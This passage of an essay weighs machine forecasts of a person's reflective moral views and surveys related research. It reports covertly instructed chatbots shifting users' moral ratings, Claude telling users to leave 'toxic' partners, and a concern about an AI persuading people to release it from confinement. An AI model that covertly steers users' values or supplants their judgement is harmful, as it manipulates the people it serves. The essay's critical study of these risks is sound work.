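The design removes the machine's incentive to steer Ana, but the forecast can still sway her. It also predicts what she would conclude if she never heard it. In that case she would give the matter little thought, so her conclusion is poor evidence about animal ethics. The forecast is more useful as a warning, because she can now make sure she thinks about animals.

### Asking for reasons

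Ana could ask the machine for the considerations that would lead her to her future conclusion, without the conclusion itself. She could then check the facts and judge the arguments, so she would still be doing the thinking. If she came to think that eating pork is wrong because of how pigs suffer, she would know what to say about pork grown from cells, and could at least begin to answer her niece about prawns.

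But a consideration can change her mind without being a good one. The documentary with the staged scenes would have changed it, so she should at least insist on true considerations. Even then, the machine has to choose among them. Suppose there are ten good points on each side, and the five that would affect her most are all against eating meat. If the machine gives her those five, she will probably end up agreeing with them. But a machine that could predict her reactions well enough could also have found five true points that would move her toward the other side, so she learns very little from seeing these five. The machine can also choose the wording. "This farm kills its pigs at six months" and "Pigs on this farm get six months outdoors" could describe the same pigs.

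She might ask the machine for the five best points on each side. That would help with eating meat, where thoughtful people disagree. It would be a bad rule in general, because giving five points for slavery and five against would make slavery look like an open question.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, restricts the machine to a short list of answers that people have approved in advance. Ana could ask vegetarians and farmers to recommend twenty books between them, and let the machine reply only with a title. It could not then write a sentence to make her feel guilty. But Armstrong and O'Rourke were worried about a machine persuading people to release it from confinement, which a single "yes" or "no" is very unlikely to do. Ana is easier to influence, because her view of the farmer's pigs depended on which of two books she read first, and the machine could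 determine that view by naming one of them.

It is also unclear how to score a machine for recommending reasons. For choices that are hard to assess afterwards, such as which research project to fund, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the machine's choice and another picked at random, then judging how much better the machine's choice did. Ana could likewise read the book the machine picks and a random one, then say which taught her more. But she can feel she has learned a lot from a book because it agrees with what she was already inclined to think.

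They also recommend asking questions whose answers don't depend on whether anybody hears them. One such question is "Which of these books contains the most factual errors?" Ana's reaction to the answer can't change the number of errors, and she still has to decide what the facts imply about eating animals.

### A thousand simulated reflections

An idealised forecast can make Ana's conclusion look more certain than it is. Suppose the machine simulates her reflecting 1,000 times, varying the order in which she reads, whom she talks to and her mood. In 900 runs she concludes that eating animals from ordinary farms is wrong, but in only 500 does she conclude that eating the farmer's happy pigs is wrong. If the machine had run one simulation for each question, it would have given her two equally definite answers, though the one about the happy pigs would have predicted her conclusion no better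 than a coin toss.

For a realist, agreement between the runs is evidence, but much weaker evidence than it looks. If each run independently had a 0.7 chance of reaching the truth, and we started from even odds, a split of 900 to 100 would make the odds that eating these animals is wrong (0.7 ÷ 0.3)^800 to 1, a number with 295 digits. But if the runs were independent and of that quality, about 700 of the 1,000 would agree, and practically never as many as 900. The runs agree so often because they all start with Ana, including her upbringing and blind spots. They resemble Elga's group of advisers who always end up agreeing with one another.

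With more modest invented figures, suppose there is a 0.6 chance of a split like this if eating the animals is wrong, and a 0.3 chance if it isn't, because her temperament might push most runs the same way whether or not it is wrong. Her credence would rise from 0.5 to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3), or about 0.67. An even split would leave her credence at 0.5 if it is equally likely in both cases. A million runs would measure the split more precisely, but they wouldn't remove errors the runs share. The realist would learn more by starting some runs with a different upbringing and checking whether they still agree.

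Those altered runs are less useful to an idealising subjectivist, because he wants to know what *Ana* would conclude. The 900 runs nearly settle the question for him, if he can explain the other 100. If she was exhausted in all 100, or believed something false about farms, they weren't ideal reflection and he can discard them. But if those were the only runs in which she spent a year on a farm, she may have been better informed in them than in the other 900. If the runs split evenly and she made no mistake in any of them, he still has no answer about the happy pigs.

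The machine could report more than a count. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, uses "spread" for how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, "muddle" for how far they contradict themselves, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain them to the person today. He wanted a young AI to stop or call a programmer, not guess, when spread and muddle grew too high. He also rejected simple majorities, so a weak and muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent. He was writing about many people, but the same could be true of many runs for one person. Six hundred runs in which Ana mildly approves of eating the pigs might count for less than a hundred in which it horrifies her.

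Yudkowsky would require less agreement to heed a warning than to follow an instruction. If there were an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand, he would not urge anyone to eat more of it, but he would stop people from destroying cheesecakes. Similarly, an even split about the farmer's pigs gives Ana no reason to believe eating them is wrong, but it may be enough reason to order beans while she thinks about it.

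### Who chooses the procedure?

Somebody had to decide what the simulated Anas would read and whom they would meet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "indirect normativity" to mean specifying a process that would work out the values, instead of listing them. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a short version, defining the value of a possible world as how good the speaker would judge it after an idealised process of reflection.

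Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make such a process exact. He starts with a mathematical model of one person's brain and places it in a hypothetical environment with an unlimited computer. The AI's goal depends on what that person eventually decides. The AI doesn't have to run the whole simulation, as long as it can reason about the likely result. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define and very hard to calculate. Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, his proposal was the first precisely specified goal that wasn't obviously terrible, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

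If Ana asked what this procedure would lead her to believe about eating animals, she would no longer have to wonder what the machine meant by "ideal". But an exact procedure can still be a bad one, and readers of Christiano's LessWrong summary, *Formalizing value extrapolation*, found several ways this one might go wrong. The simulated person has to build her own surroundings from nothing, so her early decisions could affect everything she thinks later. She might create attractive companions and never return to the question. Christiano noted that she would soon realise she was hypothetical, and might change her mind about how much hypothetical people matter. One reader asked what would happen if the brain were Hitler's. Ana can choose her own brain, but she would still have to decide between her brain today and her brain at eighteen.

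Ana might specify either of two procedures. In the first, she spends a thousand years in a library with every fact about farming. In the second, she also experiences, as vividly as possible, a pig's life from birth to slaughter. She might end the first thinking that eating animals is permissible and the second thinking that it is wrong, without making a factual mistake in either. Someone who prefers the second procedure thinks that feeling what the pig feels would help her see what matters, while someone who prefers the first may think that it would overwhelm her judgement. They already disagree about how much the pig's experience should count, which is a large part of what Ana wanted the machine to settle. If she learns both results before choosing a procedure, she is choosing the answer herself.

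Some requirements are less partisan. Vegetarians and farmers can agree that Ana should reason consistently and believe nothing false about how pigs live. If every procedure that met those requirements led to the same view, it wouldn't matter which one she chose. Philosophers' disagreement suggests that requirements like these may not be enough to settle on one view, although no philosopher has had a thousand years to think or known all the facts.

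Yudkowsky would let people's own wishes shape the procedure ("extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated"). He would first ask a person which of her desires she wants to count. Ana might leave out her love of bacon. But today's Ana would make that choice, using the judgement she hoped to improve. Asking a wiser Ana to choose instead would require a procedure for finding out what the wiser Ana would say.

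### Choosing what she would not regret

A LessWrong contributor proposed in 2014 that the machine could predict regret instead of an ideal adviser's advice. The contributor argued that an adviser like Railton's has to be perfectly rational in pursuing what is good for someone, which under the usual definitions of rationality already requires a theory of what is good.

The machine would map out the choices a person might make and the events that might follow, up to some date, with a probability for each. For every path, it would check whether she would have chosen differently if she had started with the knowledge and beliefs she has at the end, and whether her later self, sent back in time, would choose differently. If the answer to either is yes, the path counts as regretted. The probability of regret is the total probability of the regretted paths, and the person should act to keep it low.

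Suppose Ana has a 0.6 chance of regret if she keeps eating meat and a 0.1 chance if she gives it up. Under the proposal, she should give it up. That is advice about what to do, and her regrets might be mistaken, so it doesn't establish whether eating animals is wrong.

The pill that removes her concern for animals causes more trouble. Once she has taken it, she will never regret it. The first check may miss this problem, even though today's Ana would refuse the pill if she knew what it did. The check gives her the beliefs of her later self as well as the knowledge, including the belief that there is nothing wrong with eating meat. With that belief, she might take the pill happily. To prevent this, the machine's designers would have to separate what the later Ana had learned from what the pill had done to her. If they could do that, they could also have told Ana how far to trust the original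 forecast.

The contributor admitted that there was no proof that the probability of regret would stabilize as the date moved further into the future. A probability of zero isn't always a good sign, because both God and someone who never thinks about anything could have it.

### What to hold fixed

When Ana specifies a procedure, she also has to decide which of her present opinions it may change. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes the environment in which someone reflects from the strategy she uses there. A conservative strategy protects some of her opinions from revision, while an open-minded one aims to learn as much as possible without favouring any view. Most strategies fall between the two, and the essay advises nearly everyone against either extreme.

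Ana could reflect conservatively by holding fixed that it is wrong to cause great pain for a small pleasure, and asking what she would then conclude about farms, happy pigs and prawns. The machine could give her a more predictable answer, and she would recognise it as hers. If she held nothing fixed, she might discover that she had been thinking about animals in entirely the wrong way, but she would still have to commit to something before she could reach a conclusion.

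If moral realism is true, a person should commit to a moral view once she knows enough to see the right answer. The essay rejects realism and argues that without it there is no obviously correct moment to commit. What she could lose by trusting a long and open-minded reflection depends on what she already believes. Someone with no settled view about animals risks little. A vegetarian who has organised her life around sparing animals could lose a conviction that matters to her, and might gain no independent truth in exchange.

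Ana is undecided about meat, so she can easily be open-minded about it. But she is certain that torturing cats is wrong, and if a simulated reflection concluded that it was acceptable, she would reasonably suspect the simulation. Yet holding an opinion fixed also preserves any mistake in it. A slave owner's son who held fixed that slavery was acceptable would still have believed it after a thousand years in the library.

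Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that people can't forever try to approximate who they would become under ideal conditions, and that they have to create themselves, often here and now. Before the machine can predict what Ana would conclude, she has to specify which of her opinions it should leave unchanged, and she can only use her present judgement to choose them.

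## How well do existing systems predict moral judgements, and how do their users respond?

Unlike the machine in Ana's story, no existing system can simulate her spending a thousand years in a library. The closest systems do one of two simpler jobs. Some predict what people in general would say about a situation, and others try to predict what one particular person would say, based on her stated principles or things she has written. Ana needs the second kind, but the first is easier to build because a developer can collect judgements from thousands of strangers.

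### What most people would say

The best-known system of the first kind is Delphi, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021. A user typed a short description of an act, and Delphi returned a short verdict. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) reproduces some of these verdicts: killing a bear was wrong, killing one to save your child was okay, killing one to please your child was bad, and exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child was wrong.

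Delphi's developers trained it on existing collections of descriptions of situations that people hired online had judged. Many of the descriptions came from Reddit, particularly a forum called "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were at fault. The judges whose backgrounds were recorded were overwhelmingly white and American. Some of the judgements were practical advice rather than moral judgements. For example, Delphi answered "It's bad" to "Drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy". Talat and colleagues argue that such a system could at best reproduce the answers that one population would have given at one time.

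Talat and colleagues object mainly that Delphi presented a prediction as a judgement. The developers called it a model of descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe about right and wrong. But Delphi gave users the answer "It's wrong", which is a different claim from "Most of the people we asked would say it's wrong". Talat and colleagues think that any model that generates moral judgements creates and reinforces norms, whatever its makers intend, and that an average of existing opinions can't replace the debate and dissent through which those opinions change. A version of Delphi trained on the views of European merchants in 1750 might have predicted their approval of the slave trade very accurately.

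The developers could have addressed the first complaint by rewording the output as a descriptive claim, like the forecast Ana heard. Rewording wouldn't have addressed the second complaint, or the problem that averages hide disagreement.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared people with several language models on imaginary choices between two patients who need the same kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. The researchers put the same 14 choices to each model 60 times. People departed from the majority choice in 17.3 per cent of their responses, but the models did so in only 0.2 to 6.2 per cent. One model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, preferred patients with fewer dependants, unlike most people. Training the models further on a small set of human decisions brought them closer to people, but they still expressed uncertainty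 differently.

A system that always predicts the most popular answer is accurate when nearly everybody agrees, but it does badly on Ana's question. If it had predicted that every philosopher in the 2020 survey thought eating animals was permissible, it would have been wrong about nearly half of them.

### An adviser that starts from the user's principles

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, proposed software that would base its advice on each user's own values. In their example, a shopper cares about animal suffering but doesn't have time to find out which eggs are really free range. She would tell the software her principles, and it would gather the facts, recommend the eggs that fitted them best, and possibly rank the other options too. If she couldn't state her principles, it could ask what she thought about various cases and work out rules from her answers.

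The proposal borrows from Firth's ideal observer. Firth's standard is the same for everybody, but this adviser would tell people what they ought to do *if* they hold certain principles. It could give a vegetarian and a pig farmer opposite recommendations without telling them whose principles were right.

The adviser could help Ana in the shop by looking up the farm a chop came from. It would be less helpful about the farmer's happy pigs, because its recommendation would depend on how bad she thinks a painless death is for a pig, and she hasn't decided. It could infer an answer from what she says about other cases, but if the two reading orders would lead her to different views, her answers today might not imply either view.

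Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, object that the adviser assumes a user has stable values that she can enter and then rely on. Psychological research suggests that people's moral values change over time and that their judgements vary with the wording of a choice. A user might update her settings once she noticed a change, but by then she could already have acted on outdated advice. Liu and colleagues don't regard all this variation as a defect, since people have to respond to new situations. To keep up, an adviser would have to learn and predict each user's priorities in every situation where she might use it. That is close to the machine Ana consults, and Liu and colleagues thought in 2022 that it might as well count as artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly a person's range of abilities.

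### Learning from what one person has written

A developer could also train a language model on a person's own writing instead of asking them questions. In 2023 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and two colleagues did this with the works of Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, had the model answer each one four times, and asked people to identify the real answer among the five. Experts on Dennett's work chose correctly 51 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The model evidently imitated Dennett well. But an answer can sound like Dennett without being what he thinks, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well the model would predict his opinions.

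Accurate prediction matters more than style in medicine, where doctors treating an unconscious patient often try to do what she would have chosen, and usually ask her family. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed the research and found that relatives and other stand-ins correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences 68 per cent of the time. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues, including Savulescu, proposed an alternative, a *personalised patient preference predictor*. This was a language model to be trained on material such as the patient's emails, social-media posts and earlier medical decisions. They argued that it was technically feasible but didn't build one.

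The predictor would avoid two of the difficulties in Ana's case. An unconscious patient can't hear the prediction, so it can't change what she would choose. Her choice also has authority over her treatment because it is hers. If she would have refused a ventilator, that is normally reason enough not to use one, even if her doctors think refusing is unwise. Ana's opinion doesn't have that authority over whether eating animals is wrong, at least if idealising subjectivism is false.

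*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested four models on two cases drawn from medical records, one about cancer treatment and one about chest discomfort. All four changed their recommendations in response to the patient's stated values, but by different amounts and in different directions. They also differed in how aggressive their recommended treatment was. In the chest discomfort case, GPT-5.2 scored 4.0 for aggressiveness and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 2.0. Every model acknowledged the patient's values every time she stated them, so a patient couldn't tell from the acknowledgement how much her values had changed the recommendation. The test didn't compare the recommendations with what any real patient would have chosen.

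### Eight people on Reddit

Lee and Goldwasser (2025), in *Towards Characterizing Subjectivity of Individuals through Modeling Value Conflicts and Trade-offs*, checked predictions against individuals' own moral verdicts. They used the Reddit forum that had supplied much of Delphi's data and picked the eight users who had commented most. These eight had made 18,669 judgements about other people's quarrels, at least 1,782 each. The task was to predict whether a given user would find the poster's behaviour acceptable.

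The researchers scored the predictions with macro F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 100 and gives the two verdicts equal weight, even if one is much rarer than the other. About two-thirds of the verdicts were "acceptable", so a system that always predicted "acceptable" would be right about two-thirds of the time but score only about 40.

Lee and Goldwasser first trained separate small models on each user's past verdicts. The best type scored 70.9. They then gave the task to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and varied what they showed it about the user:

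| What GPT-4o saw | All eight users | Two users who rarely found fault |
|---|---|---|
| Comments by other users, chosen at random | 72.2 | 64.5 |
| The user's own comments, chosen at random | 75.0 | 73.3 |
| The user's own comments on similar situations | 76.8 | 72.9 |
| How the user had traded off similar conflicting values | 78.1 | 73.1 |

GPT-4o scored 72.2 with no information about the person (first row), because people agree about many quarrels and the model was trained on text about plenty of them. Adding information about the person raised the score by about six points at most. It helped more with the two users who judged behaviour unacceptable less than 8 per cent of the time. For them, including any of their own comments raised the score by nearly nine points, and choosing the comments carefully added no reliable improvement.

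So a system can score well even if it has learned little about the individual. To find out how much it had learned about her, Ana would need to know how much better it did with her own writings than with a stranger's. Hardly anyone leaves as much evidence as these eight people. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, and a newer one might do better on the first row, the last row or both.

None of these tests measured how well a system predicts what people would believe after reflection, or years later. Lee and Goldwasser split each user's verdicts at random into training and test sets, so the comments given to GPT-4o could include some written after the verdict it had to predict. The posts run from 2014 to 2023, so a researcher could instead train on a user's early verdicts and test on the late ones, if the user stayed that long. But that would still test predictions of new verdicts on new quarrels,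 whereas Ana's forecast is about a change of mind on a question she has already considered.

A test of such forecasts would also need careful scoring. Suppose 1,000 people answer a moral question today and again in ten years, and 900 of them give the same answer both times. A machine that only repeated today's answers would be 90 per cent accurate, but wrong about all 100 people who changed their minds. Since Ana's opinion will change, she would want to know the machine's record on those 100.

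### A stranger on a bridge

It is also unclear how Ana would react to a forecast from a real system. The nearest evidence comes from people who received moral advice from chatbots. This evidence is indirect, because a chatbot's advice is not a forecast of the user's own belief. But in both cases, someone who is still making up her mind reads a machine's conclusion.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports an online experiment from May 2023. Participants read advice before judging whether it was right to push a stranger off a bridge into the path of a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. The advice was for or against sacrificing one person to save five, and it came with or without an argument. The researchers attributed it to either ChatGPT or an unnamed moral adviser. The analysis covers the 1,269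 participants who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. The table gives the share who thought it right to push the stranger.

| Advice from | Advised to sacrifice one | Advised not to |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

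The direction of the advice made a difference of at least 43 percentage points. Whether the advice included an argument, and who gave it, made no difference that the researchers could distinguish from chance. Ana's forecast also comes without reasons, but it may influence her more than she expects, because in this study a bare conclusion moved people about as much as a reasoned one.

Participants found the advice more plausible when it came with an argument, so they noticed the argument. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a dilemma welcome any advice that relieves them of the choice, and find justifications afterwards. The data fit that explanation, but the researchers didn't measure relief.

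The experiment had no group that judged without advice, so it can't show how far each kind of advice moved people. Other research has found that most people think it wrong to push the stranger. If that was also true of these participants, the advice in favour moved them more than the advice against. The situation was imaginary, and taking part lasted about five minutes. People who have never thought about whether to push a stranger off a bridge may be easier to sway than Ana, who has eaten meat all her life and argues with her brother about it. By the time the researchers wrote up the experiment, ChatGPT no longer took a side on this dilemma.

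The results give reason to doubt that rewording Delphi's output would have changed how people used it. If a chatbot's verdict influences people as much as a moral adviser's, a report of what most people think might influence them as much too. This is a guess, because nobody in the experiment saw such a report.

### Two weeks later

Moral judgements that people give just after reading advice may not last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied a final sample of 53 young adults recruited through the University of Hong Kong. Participants read descriptions of eight events, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. They rated how immoral each event was from 1 to 9, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated it again. Forty-seven of them gave a third rating 14 to 16 days later.

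For four of the events, the chatbot discussed the event with the participant and had secret instructions to change her rating. It was to make her more lenient if she had given a rating above 5, and stricter if she had given one below 5. For the other four, she talked to a different chatbot about something harmless, such as whether she preferred cats or dogs.

Ratings moved in the intended direction whether the chatbot tried to make people stricter or more lenient. Among the 26 people it had tried to make stricter about at least one event, the average rating for those events rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the conversation, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Attempts at leniency had a smaller effect, with the average among all 47 people falling from 7.5 to 7.0, and then to 6.8. The average for events they hadn't discussed barely changed during the session. The conversations had much less effect on how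 severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer.

The title somewhat overstates the experiment's results. Teng and colleagues write that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the ratings just after the conversation and at the follow-up did not differ significantly. People who give an extreme rating also tend to give a less extreme one the next time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. By the follow-up, ratings above 5 had fallen for the undiscussed events as well, so some of the lasting leniency may not have been caused by the chatbot. Because the experiment compared talking about the event with talking about cats, it can't separate the effect of the secret instructions from the effect of thinking about the event for another five minutes, although extra thought alone wouldn't obviously make people stricter about one event and more lenient about another.

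The researchers infer that participants didn't realise the chatbot was steering them, because they rated both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. That is weak evidence, since people can like someone they know is steering them. Still, the experiment resembles the risk Ana faces from a company that sells plant-based sausages. A chatbot with an undisclosed goal changed people's moral ratings after five minutes, and at least some of the change seems to have lasted two weeks. It is unknown whether any of it would last ten years.

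### Users who ask for a verdict

In both experiments, researchers chose to give participants a machine's view, but outside the laboratory some people ask for one. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Among other things, they looked for users who handed their moral judgements over to Claude.

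Users in this group asked questions such as "am I wrong" and "who is right". In conversations about romantic relationships, Claude described their partners as "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told them to leave, without helping them work out what they themselves valued. The users rarely pushed back. The most serious category was conversations in which people systematically left moral judgement to the chatbot. The researchers' example of what such a person might say is "I only trust your ethical guidance". Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations fell into this category. At the researchers' illustrative figure of 100 million conversations a day, that would be at least 10,000 a day.

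These figures count conversations in which a chatbot *could* have displaced somebody's own judgement. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case in which it had. But their method would have missed most such cases, because it could detect one only if the user came to regret a judgement and said so in the same conversation. Claude models rated the conversations, and more than 95 per cent of their ratings were within one level of a human's. But there were only four levels, so a "mild" rating would count as close even if the human had chosen "moderate". Anthropic employs some of the researchers, and people who use other chatbots may behave differently.

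The analysis also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received a thumbs-up more often than average. Users may like being agreed with, or may be grateful when somebody else decides. A company that adjusted Ana's machine to please its customers might find that "Eating animals is wrong" got better ratings than "In ten years you will believe that eating animals is wrong". It would then have a commercial reason to make the mistake that Talat and colleagues found in Delphi.
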